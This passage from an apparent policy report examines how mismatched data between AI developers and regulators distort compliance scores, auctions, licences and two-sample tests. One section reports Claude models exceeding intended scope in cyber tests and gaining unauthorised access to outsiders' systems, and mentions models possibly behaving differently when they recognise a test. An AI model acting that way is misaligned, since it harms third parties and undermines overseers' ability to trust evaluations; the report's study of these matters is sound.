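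The three driving sources describe different populations of miles and different events. Lin and colleagues establish that data mismatch is a serious candidate explanation, but they do not estimate how much each difference changes a crash rate.

### Language models: the tasks and the set-up

Evaluators have to hold more constant when they test a language model, because the result depends on the prompt, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, separate two assumptions behind tests for dangerous abilities. The first is that the tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and the second is that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Data mismatch concerns the first assumption, while a weak prompt or a missing tool undermines the second and can make a capable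 model look harmless.

The compliance score S(w; x) therefore becomes S(w, h; x), where h is the set-up around the model. If a developer and an outside evaluator use different tasks and different set-ups, only the total difference between their scores is visible. They can go further by running both set-ups on both sets of tasks, with the same version of the model. Here is an invented example:

| | Developer's tasks | Evaluator's tasks |
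|---|---|---|
| Developer's set-up | 70% | 64% |
| Evaluator's set-up | 60% | 50% |

The two scores differ by 20 points. Changing the tasks accounts for 6 of those points with the developer's set-up and 10 with the evaluator's. There is no single correct figure for the tasks' share, because better tools add 14 points on the evaluator's tasks and 10 on the developer's. But the grid shows that the tasks explain at most half of the difference, which neither side could have learned from its own score.

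A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how much a result's meaning can depend on the test's set-up. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

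Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. That figure is for one kind of task under permissive conditions and is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests built by an outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although they had been told they had no internet access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts and found no others as severe.

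Comparing four in 481 million with 21 per cent would repeat the mistake of comparing crash counts without comparing miles. Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The initial scan for signs of internet access passed only 9.2 million of them to the second stage. The two investigations also covered different models and counted different events. These results do not show that the institute and Anthropic would disagree if they ran the same test.

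The search also shows that a developer may not know what its own data contain. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It missed another set, which included the fourth incident, and noticed those transcripts only while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

### When the outsider relies on the developer's evidence

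Outside assessors do not always rely on their own data. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability with those tasks without more hard ones. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

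This is a sensible way to assess a model in ten working days, and METR disclosed the arrangement. But an evaluator that agrees with a developer after reading the developer's scores has not confirmed them with a second measurement.

Seeing more of a developer's evidence can also make a reviewer less confident. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of the models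 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both versions of the report covered the same developer and monitoring system, and the reviewers attributed their lower opinion to the unpublished examples. Their result was a judgement, not a score, so it can't be compared numerically with the sepsis results. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

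Outside reviewers and developers can also disagree when they share evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research by then. This disagreement remained despite METR's access to so much of Anthropic's data, which suggests that it came at least partly from how each side interpreted the evidence or the threshold.

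COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, under which a given score means the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show that two analyses can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Giving both sides identical records would not have settled the dispute, because they were using different measures of fairness.

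### Whose use of a general-purpose model counts?

Michigan's patients are a plausible target population for a decision about using a sepsis model in Michigan. A language model has no such obvious population. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers use the same models to plan lessons as programmers use to write software, and that an overall score has to combine such uses somehow. If use k has failure rate f_k and receives weight a_k, the combined rate is

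F = Σ a_k × f_k, with the weights adding up to 1

The weights are a policy choice that can look like a technical detail. Suppose a model has three uses with these made-up figures:

| Use | Failure rate | Share of users | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans and other writing | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Programming | 6% | 10% | 60% |
| Health questions | 3% | 20% | 10% |

The combined failure rate is 1.9 per cent if each user counts equally, but 4.2 per cent if each request does, because programmers send so many requests. With a limit of 3 per cent, the model passes on the first count and fails on the second, although both cover the same customers in the same month. A third regulator might care most about harm and so give health questions most of the weight, despite their small share of the traffic.

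Average failure rates are a poor measure of rare and severe misuse. If ten requests in a million came from people trying to make a weapon and the model helped all ten, its failure rate across all requests would be 0.001 per cent. The relevant population for a rule against such help is the people who would try to get it, including those who would rephrase a request after a refusal. A representative sample of ordinary conversations would include almost none of them.

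Public benchmarks, secret government tests and tests built from real usage each cover a different part of this problem. A public benchmark gives regulators and developers the same tasks, so it is useful for checking whether their set-ups differ, but it is weaker evidence about any group of users. Developers may also have trained on the questions, deliberately or not. Lin and colleagues cite research in which conclusions from established benchmarks changed when researchers collected new test sets.

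A secret government test makes that kind of leakage less likely and can concentrate on the rare cases that matter most, such as requests for help with an attack. But officials have to imagine the cases, and the developer cannot easily check whether they resemble what users do. If the two sides' scores differ, the developer cannot run the secret tasks through its own set-up to find out why.

Data from real usage best represents a model's current users. It also reduces the risk that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists as a possible limitation of its risk assessment. But the developer usually holds the records, as Waymo holds its mileage, and existing users are a selected group. Someone who got a bad answer about a medicine may have stopped asking, so the logs contain fewer of the questions that the model handles badly. The logs also provide little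 evidence about future users or about what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards.

For everyday failures, a regulator would probably do best to test on a sample of real usage, as long as it states whether it is counting users, requests or harm. For rare and severe misuse, secret tests written for the purpose seem more suitable, run with safeguards both on and off. The developer and the regulator could also both run the same public benchmark. If their results differed, that would suggest a difference in set-up or model version, since the data would be the same.

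## How does a mismatch change what developers do?

A developer has to spend money on compliance before it knows the result of the regulator's test. If its model might score lower on the regulator's data than on the developer's own data, it can spend more on compliance, stay out of the market, train for the regulator's test, or argue that the regulator should use different data. The auction model of Bornstein and colleagues is a useful starting point because it specifies what a developer stands to gain and lose, although it assumes no mismatch.

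### An auction in which everybody pays

The auction, called CIRCA (Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction), has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a compliance threshold. Building a model that just reaches it costs an amount p, the threshold price.
2. Each developer decides whether to take part and how much to spend on making its model compliant. This spending, b, is its bid.
3. The regulator tests the models, rejects those below the threshold and lets developers deploy the rest.
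4. The regulator pairs the passing models at random. The more compliant model in each pair earns its developer a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review.

Nobody gets their spending back, which makes this an "all-pay" auction. If deployment is worth v_d to a developer and the premium is worth v_p, its profit is:

| Result | Profit |
|---|---|
| Model fails | −b |
| Model passes but loses its pairing | v_d − b |
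| Model passes and wins its pairing | v_d + v_p − b |

One of the model's two assumptions is that greater compliance always costs more. To support it, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of faces and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent. A measure of the difference in error rates between racial groups fell at every step, from 22.55 to 9.38. They used balanced test data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a different population.

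The paper's other assumption is that the regulator's and developers' data come from the same distribution. It defines compliance as a model's average score over that distribution, so both sides' scores for a model are equal by definition, with no sampling error.

With a pass mark and no premium, a developer gains nothing by spending more than p, so everyone who enters spends exactly p. The paper calls this baseline Reserve Thresholding. The premium changes the result, because extra spending now improves the chance of beating a rival. Bornstein and colleagues derive a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own bid, in which every participant bids more than p:

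b* = p + v_p F(v_p) − ∫₀^(v_p) F(z) dz

Here F(z) is the share of rivals who value the premium at z or less. The reported gains over Reserve Thresholding are about 20 per cent in compliance spending and 15 per cent in participation. They come from the model's own formulas and vary with the threshold price. At a price of 0.5, with values spread uniformly, the average bid is about 0.561, 12 per cent above the baseline. No regulator has run the auction. According to Maryland Today's *Researchers Develop Market Approach to Greater AI Safety*, someone would first have to set up a regulatory body and develop methods for evaluating model safety.

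### A bid that is high enough on only one dataset

For uniform values, and a premium worth no more than p/2, the best bid is

b* = p + v_p² × ln(p) / (p − 1)

With a threshold price of 0.5 and a premium worth 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.04 × 1.386, or about 0.555. The developer has a 55 per cent chance of winning the premium. If the developer values deployment at 0.6, its expected profit is about 0.16.

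Now suppose that cost equals compliance, so that spending 0.555 buys a score of 0.555 on the developer's data, and that the regulator's data score the same model 0.06 lower. The model gets 0.495, the regulator rejects it, and the developer loses the whole 0.555. (This is an illustration using the paper's formula, not a result of the paper.)

The auction leads developers to exceed the threshold, but only by as much as competition for the premium makes worthwhile. If every model unexpectedly scored 0.06 lower on the regulator's data, about 58 per cent of participating developers would fail, because they would have bid less than 0.56.

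### When moving the threshold helps

The regulator can correct for a difference that is the same for every developer. If every model scores 0.06 lower on the regulator's data, it can reduce the threshold from 0.50 to 0.44, and the same models will pass as on the developers' data. The pairings are unaffected because both models in each pair lose 0.06. This makes sense only if the developers' data better represent the target population. If the regulator's data do, the lower scores are more accurate and the threshold should stay at 0.50.

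Changing the threshold can't correct for a mismatch that affects developers differently. Suppose developer A's model scores 0.58 on A's data and developer B's model scores 0.56 on B's data. The regulator's sample contains few people like A's customers, so A's model scores 0.05 lower on it, while B's scores only 0.01 lower. B now wins the premium by 0.55 to 0.53, and no threshold can put A back ahead. Whether it is a mistake for B to win depends, again, on the target population.

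Developers also have less incentive to compete when the difference varies from one developer to another. If each developer's difference is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.06, A's lead of 0.02 gives it only a 59 per cent chance of beating B, and spending a little more would barely improve those odds. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the random pairings or sharing out the premium by rank, so that a good model doesn't lose out because it was paired with a better one. Those changes would remove the luck in the pairings but not the mismatch.

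### Spending more or staying out

A developer that knows its model will score 0.06 lower, while its rivals' scores stay the same, should spend 0.06 more. In the example, it would spend 0.615 and expect a profit of about 0.10 instead of 0.16. If deployment were worth only 0.48 to it, the extra cost would turn a small expected profit into a loss, and it would stay out.

A developer is more likely to know roughly how large the difference might be, but not its direction. The next table shows the developer's best response if the difference is normally distributed around zero, deployment is worth 0.6, and the pass mark is 0.5 with no premium.

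| Standard deviation of the difference | Best spending | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 99% | 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.56 | 98% | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.60 | 95% | −0.03 |

As uncertainty grows, the developer first adds a larger safety margin and then, in the last row, stays out of the market. A developer that values deployment at 0.9 would still enter in that row and would spend 0.61. The same uncertainty can therefore make some models more compliant and keep others off the market, namely those worth least to their developers, which could include tools for small groups of patients.

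The closest existing theory comes from bank regulation. Regulators use stress tests to estimate whether banks would survive a crisis, and they can keep the details of the test secret. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that secrecy can make banks invest too little in socially desirable assets for fear of failing. An easier test can solve that problem, although some disclosure may still be better, such as when capital shortfalls are not very costly. An earlier summary of the work, Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), mentions banks' complaint that they could prepare as well as possible and still have an unexpected and costly failure. It also mentions evidence that regulatory uncertainty reduces lending. An AI developer that doesn't know the regulator's data has much the same fear of unpredictable failure as a bank that doesn't know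 the regulator's model.

### Tuning to the regulator's data

Disclosure also has a drawback, which Leitner and Williams call gaming. Suppose a developer could recover the missing 0.06 either by improving the model for everyone, at a cost of 0.06, or by training it on cases like the regulator's, at a cost of 0.01. The regulator's score would be the same, so the developer would choose the cheaper option. This is a problem if the regulator's cases don't represent the people whom the rule protects, because the developer then pays to improve the model for the wrong population.

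Keeping the test secret helps only partly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers and 51 groups of users, in which benchmarks reward a different mix of abilities from the one users need. When the simulated evaluator made its benchmarks private, the gap between scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most of them but widened on a few, depending on which abilities the private versions rewarded. The simulated developers also compare the score they expected with the score they got, and adjust their beliefs about what the benchmark rewards. A regulator that tests every new version of a model on the same secret data would leak information about what its test rewards in the same way. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in practice.

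A regulator can instead publish the rule and keep the cases it will check unpredictable. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), another simulation, finds that when firms can calculate fixed rules in advance, they settle at the boundary. It recommends keeping the law public but choosing at random which conduct to inspect. For an AI test, the regulator could announce the population and the sampling method, then draw new cases each time. Developers could still prepare for the population without being able to memorise the cases.

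### Arguing over which data count

Lobbying the regulator over which data to use can be cheaper than improving the model. The lender in the first section has a disparate impact ratio of 0.90 on its past applicants and 0.70 on a national sample. If it can persuade the regulator that only applicants matter, it passes without changing its model. Such lobbying is hard to police because the lender may be right about which data matter.

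deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, models an extreme version in which the developer itself declares how its product's use divides among different contexts. The auditor then draws test cases in the declared proportions. In 500 simulated worlds, each product had eight contexts with failure rates between 1 and 12 per cent, and the rule required an overall failure rate below 5 per cent. Most products were worse than that. If their developers declared the true mix, these products had a 0.2 per cent chance of getting a certificate. When developers were free to exaggerate the share of easy contexts, the chance rose to 45.7 per cent.

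deVadoss's remedy is to compare the declared mix with real use after deployment and charge the developer a penalty based on squared errors. At a penalty weight of 10, with a certificate worth 1, the chance fell back to 0.2 per cent. But no finite penalty guarantees complete honesty. For a small exaggeration, the gain is roughly proportional to its size and the penalty to its square, so a sufficiently small lie can still pay. In the simulation, 12 per cent of developers still misstated the mix at that weight, though by very little.

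The penalty has a more serious drawback, which is that honest developers pay it too. Its expected value is

weight × (squared distance between the declared and true mixes + 1 − sum of the squared true shares)

Only the first term in the brackets depends on honesty. In deVadoss's simulated worlds, the other terms add up to about 0.78 on average, so at a weight of 10 an honest developer would expect a penalty of about 7.8 for a certificate worth 1. The simulation doesn't let developers opt out, but a real developer would. The regulator could fix this by penalizing only the distance between the declared and observed mixes, which would preserve the incentive to be honest. The regulator would still need to see how people actually use the product.

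### What the auction paper leaves unmodelled

Bornstein and colleagues suggest sharing data or comparing distributions as remedies for a mismatch, but "explicit protocols or mathematical formulations are left as future work". Their profit function has no term for a difference between the developer's score and the regulator's, and the developers in their model hold no beliefs about the regulator's data. So the equilibrium does not show how large a safety margin developers would choose under a mismatch, or how many would decline to participate.

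The proposed remedies would also change developers' incentives. A developer allowed to contribute only part of its data can choose the part on which its model does best, and one required to contribute everything may stay out to protect its customers' privacy or its trade secrets. The profit function should therefore include the costs of pooling data. Comparing the distributions requires a statistical test and a threshold for how much difference is acceptable, and the paper specifies neither.

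### Rules that a mixture of bad models can pass

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design a market that compliant developers want to enter and non-compliant ones don't. Each developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets how its earnings depend on its model's test results. With a good set of licences, compliant developers can expect to earn more than the fee, while non-compliant ones can't expect to recover it.

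They prove that such licences exist if and only if the evidence distributions that the rule forbids form a closed, convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a model. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and "closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its own boundary. A set with both properties is called a credal set, hence the name credal regulation. The condition applies to the forbidden distributions, not to the range of populations that the rule covers.

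Convexity matters because average earnings are linear. Suppose the entry fee is 15, and a licence would earn 14 on average with model g and 12 with model h. A developer that tosses a coin to decide which model handles each case would earn 13 on average, so the licence deters the mixture as well. A licence that attracts the mixture would have to earn more than 15 on average with at least one of the two models, so it would attract that model too. No set of licences can therefore enforce a rule that bans g and h but allows the mixture.

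This rules out perfect enforcement of one obvious answer to data mismatch, which is to require a pass on both sides' data. Suppose the rule demands at least 80 per cent accuracy on each dataset:

| | Developer's data | Regulator's data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model g | 95% | 70% | Fails |
| Model h | 70% | 95% | Fails |
| Coin toss between them | 82.5% | 82.5% | Passes |

Singh and colleagues point out that if failing any item on a checklist makes a model non-compliant, the set of non-compliant models is usually not convex, even if the set that fails each item is. The regulator could ban every mixture of failing models, but that would also reject an ordinary model that scored 82.5 per cent on both datasets. It could instead set a limit on the average of the two scores, which would satisfy the theorem, but then g and h would both pass.

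A limit on the demographic parity gap has the same problem. One model might approve 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, and another the reverse. Each has a gap of 40 points, yet a developer who chooses between them by coin toss would approve 60 per cent of each group.

In one experiment that illustrates the theorem, the regulator banned three distributions over three possible results. Each had the probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, in a different order. A developer mixed them equally, which gave every result a probability of one third. A regulator that tested against each banned distribution separately granted a licence, because the mixture differed from all three, but a regulator that tested against every possible mixture of them did not grant one.

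Another experiment used *Waterbirds*, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background. After 300 initial samples, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the maximum of 250, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from pictures with mismatched backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land, which make up half of the test set but only 5 per cent of the training data. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, the evidence would probably build up about a tenth as fast, so even this scheme depends on whose data the regulator uses.

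In a third experiment, developers bet on their own models' fairness, so the regulator didn't have to list the unfair distributions. Because a limit on the parity gap isn't convex, Singh and colleagues used a stricter limit on how often two people, one from each group, get different decisions. They acknowledge that this can drive away developers whose models only just comply. It can also exclude models that are well within the parity limit. If a model approves half of each group and the pairs are independent, the two decisions differ half the time, so a limit of 0.2 would exclude the model even though it has no parity gap.

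Credal regulation helps a regulator check whether developers could exploit a rule by mixing models, and it allows for sampling error, but it does not specify which population should supply the evidence. Singh and colleagues consider one developer at a time and a single unknown source of data. If the developer and regulator use different data, the same model would have a different evidence distribution on each. Singh and colleagues also assume that a developer knows its own evidence distribution when it decides whether to enter. With mismatched data, a developer may know only how its model performs on its own cases, so a non-compliant developer could enter by mistake and a compliant one could stay away.

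## How can a regulator tell that two datasets differ?

A regulator that holds both its own evaluation data and the developer's can run a two-sample test, which checks whether two datasets could have come from the same distribution. The test needs a number that measures how different the datasets are, and a way of judging whether that number is larger than chance would produce. A permutation procedure does the second job for almost any measure:

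1. Calculate the measure for the two real datasets.
2. Put all the records in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them into two new datasets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the measure for the shuffled pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count the shuffled pairs that differ at least as much as the real pair. With B shuffles and c such pairs, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

If both datasets came from the same distribution, the real split of records between them would look like any random shuffle, and a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. An example in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 70 points per dataset and 2,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001.

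A small p-value does not mean a large difference. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two pairs of artificial datasets, one pair slightly different and the other very different. Both pairs got a p-value of 0.012, the lowest possible with the number of shuffles used.

The procedure also assumes that the records are independent. If a hospital's file contains several visits by the same patient, the regulator should keep each patient's visits together when shuffling, since shuffling visits individually would produce too many false alarms.

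### Four measures of difference

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* compares one column at a time. Write F(x) for the share of records with a value of x or less. Then

D = max over x of | F_D(x) − F_R(x) |

If 30 per cent of the developer's applicants earn £25,000 or less, compared with 45 per cent of the regulator's, and the gap is no larger at any other income, D is 0.15. "Earns £25,000 or less" is a single event, so for whole populations D cannot exceed the total variation distance. D is good at detecting a general shift in incomes but poor at detecting a change in a rare group, because changing 1 per cent of the records can move it by at most 0.01.

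It also misses differences in how columns combine. Suppose half the people in each dataset belong to group B and half have low incomes. In one dataset the low incomes are spread evenly over both groups, and in the other they all belong to group B. Each column has the same distribution in both datasets, so D is zero for both columns, although an income-based model would treat the groups very differently in the second dataset. Testing many columns also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent columns and a 5 per cent threshold for each, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of columns.

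*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares whole records. It uses a kernel, which is a function k that gives a high value to similar records and a low value to dissimilar ones. For the developer's records x and the regulator's records y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where the first two averages are over pairs of different records from the same dataset. If records resemble others in their own dataset more than those in the other dataset, MMD² is positive. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the developer's applicants and 40 per cent of the regulator's were urban. With a kernel of 1 for two applicants from the same kind of area and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.50.

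A common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close two records must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it detects any difference, but with samples of realistic size it can miss one if the bandwidth is much too wide or too narrow. The value of MMD is also hard to interpret, because doubling the kernel doubles MMD² without any change in the data.

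The *Wasserstein distance*, or how much the records must change to turn one dataset into the other, is simple to calculate for one column and equal sample sizes. The regulator sorts both lists and averages the differences between values of the same rank:

W = (1/n) × Σ | x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎ |

W is about £2,667 if the incomes are £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 in one dataset and £22,000, £30,000 and £46,000 in the other. A distance in pounds is easier to discuss than an MMD value. But with several columns, somebody has to decide how many pounds of income equal a year of age. W also gives little weight to small differences, even if they move many people across the model's cut-off.

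A test based on the Wasserstein distance needs a lot of data when there are many columns. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process* (2026) finds that the smallest difference such a test reliably detects shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with one column, where n is the number of records, and almost as fast with two. With more columns, the usual bound on that difference shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of columns, so halving the bound with ten columns takes about a thousand times as much data. The problem is milder if the columns are closely related, because the records then vary in fewer ways.

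The last measure comes from a *classifier two-sample test*. The regulator labels each record with the dataset it came from, trains a classifier on half of the records to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the datasets are of equal size and come from one distribution, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent. The best possible classifier assigns each case to the dataset in which it is more common, which gives it an accuracy of

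(1 + δ)/2

where δ is the total variation distance. In the urban and rural example δ is 0.5, and guessing "developer" for urban applicants and "regulator" for rural ones is right 75 per cent of the time.

Lu and colleagues applied this test to records of automated driving by a single software version. Their classifier distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3 per cent accuracy and two regions in the same week with 66.5 per cent. The total variation distances were therefore at least about 0.07 and 0.33, subject to sampling error. The classifier's scores for individual records also helped to identify differences between the weeks, including more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes. This detail is more useful to a regulator than a p-value alone, which would indicate only that something had changed.

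The classifier gives only a lower bound on δ. If it does little better than guessing, either the datasets are similar or the classifier was too weak to find the difference. A compliance score that is an average cannot differ between two populations by more than δ, but since δ may be larger than the bound, an accuracy near 50 per cent doesn't guarantee similar scores.

### Turning text and images into numbers

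These measures work on numbers, so a regulator comparing prompts or medical scans first has to convert them into numbers. The usual method is to pass each item through a neural network and keep the list of numbers from one of its inner layers, called an embedding. Items that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings. The regulator then applies MMD or a classifier to the embeddings.

The choice of network therefore determines which differences the test can detect. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results on the same samples when the representation changes. For example, a network trained to recognise topics might give nearly the same embedding to a medical question in standard English and in a regional dialect. A test on those embeddings would not reveal that the regulator's prompts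 contained hardly any dialect. Another network's embeddings might depend heavily on length and layout, and the test would then report a difference that does not affect the model's answers.

Lu and colleagues tested embeddings of 10, 64 and 128 numbers. With each size, they concluded that the datasets differed, with classifier accuracies between about 54 and 56 per cent. But the regions of difference they found with 10 numbers had almost no overlap with those they found with 64, and they found none with 128. A regulator can therefore have some confidence that two datasets differ and still be wrong about which cases cause the difference.

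The regulator can instead compare the tested model's outputs on the two datasets. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a safety classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings. The score test is unaffected by input changes that leave the overall distribution of scores the same, while the MMD test can still detect them. This makes the score test more relevant to compliance, but it is a weakness in fairness audits. If scores rise for group A and fall for group B, the overall distribution may hardly change, so the regulator should test each group separately.

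Tests on inputs alone also miss differences in labels, such as two definitions of a bad loan. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) develops a version of MMD that tests whether the distribution of one variable given another differs between two datasets. In an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, one dataset contained more of the low digits. The test did not flag this difference, but it did detect when the pictures of each digit were brighter. A regulator could use such a test to check whether similar applicants have different recorded outcomes in the two datasets.

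### Which test detects the most?

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, measured it for 11 tests, including one of their own, on an artificial dataset called Blob whose points form clusters in two dimensions. They repeated each test 1,000 times with a 5 per cent threshold. Four of the results were:

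| Records a side | 90 | 180 | 270 | 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their new test | 14.1% | 52.6% | 93.4% | 99.9% |
| MMD combining many bandwidths | 12.3% | 40.5% | 76.7% | 93.5% |
| Classifier (random forest) | 5.8% | 18.1% | 34.3% | 55.9% |
| MMD with a standard bandwidth | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

The last test detected the difference no more often than its false-alarm rate, even with 360 records per side. It set the bandwidth to the median distance between points, which was probably too wide to detect differences inside the clusters. On images of digits, with 200 per side and a moderately difficult difference to detect, the same four tests had a power of 76.9, 58.5, 43.3 and 8.4 per cent. The classifier is at a disadvantage in such small samples because it uses half the records for training.

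A wider comparison also favours MMD for numerical data. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2026) reports 50 two-sample case studies with 200 records in each sample, each difficult enough that the best method had a power of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. MMD had an average power of 90 per cent with two numerical columns and 82 per cent with five. A version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for several columns averaged 54 per cent in both cases. For categorical data, the chi-square test, which compares counts in each cell of a table, did best at 79 per cent. Much of the data a regulator holds about people is categorical, so it may not need a more elaborate test.

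*Failing Loudly*, a 2019 benchmark, compared tests on images that researchers had altered in known ways. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated its procedure. When every image was rotated, shifted or enlarged, both MMD and separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each column typically detected the change with 200 records. When only a tenth of the images were altered, neither method detected the change at any sample size tested. Removing a whole class of images was harder to detect than altering every image. MMD needed 500 records to detect the removal, and the column-by-column tests needed 10,000. This is worrying for an audit because one of the likelier ways for a developer's data to be unrepresentative is that it lacks a kind of case, such as applicants who come through a broker.

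No single test is best in every scenario. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) compared 36 methods in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*. They found combinations of four to six methods in which at least one was almost as good as the best method in 90 to 95 per cent of scenarios. A regulator could run such a combination, provided it chooses the methods beforehand and adjusts the threshold for declaring a difference to account for the number of methods. A regulator that picked a test after seeing the results could usually find one that supported the answer it wanted.

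### A detectable difference may not matter

Even a perfect two-sample test would answer a question slightly different from the regulator's. In the urban and rural example, suppose each side has 1,000 records, and 90 per cent of the developer's applicants are urban, compared with 87 per cent of the regulator's. The standard test for two proportions gives

z = 0.03 / √(0.885 × 0.115 × 2/1,000) ≈ 2.1

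which is significant at the 5 per cent level. But the disparate impact ratio moves only from 0.91 to 0.90, and the model passes easily on both datasets.

Now suppose each side has 10 records, and 9 of the developer's are urban but only 4 of the regulator's are. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.057, so the difference isn't significant. Yet if the two populations have those shares, the ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.75 and the verdict changes from pass to fail. With 10 records a side, the test would miss a true difference of 90 against 40 per cent slightly more than half the time.

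| Urban share (developer, regulator) | Records a side | Significant? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 87% | 1,000 | Yes | 0.91 to 0.90 |
| 90%, 40% | 10 | No | 0.91 to 0.75 |

Whether a two-sample test finds a significant difference depends heavily on the number of records. With a million records in each dataset, it would find one between practically any two real datasets, but with ten it rarely would. The difference's effect on the audit verdict depends on where the model behaves differently.

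A regulator can't work out the error in a model's parity gap from the distance between the datasets alone. At a total variation distance of 0.25, the model that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues built to look unfair in only one dataset has an error of 25 percentage points in its parity gap, whereas another model could have no error on the same two datasets. The best classifier would distinguish the datasets with 62.5 per cent accuracy in both cases, so the regulator couldn't use that accuracy to tell which model it was auditing.

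Some methods look for shifts likely to harm a model's performance. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes one called Detectron, which needs no labels. It checks whether classifiers that agree on familiar data can be made to disagree on the new data. If they disagree easily, the familiar data are a poor guide to how the model should handle the new cases. This is closer to what a regulator needs, but it concerns the model's general reliability, not the particular score in the rule.

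### Testing the score against a tolerance

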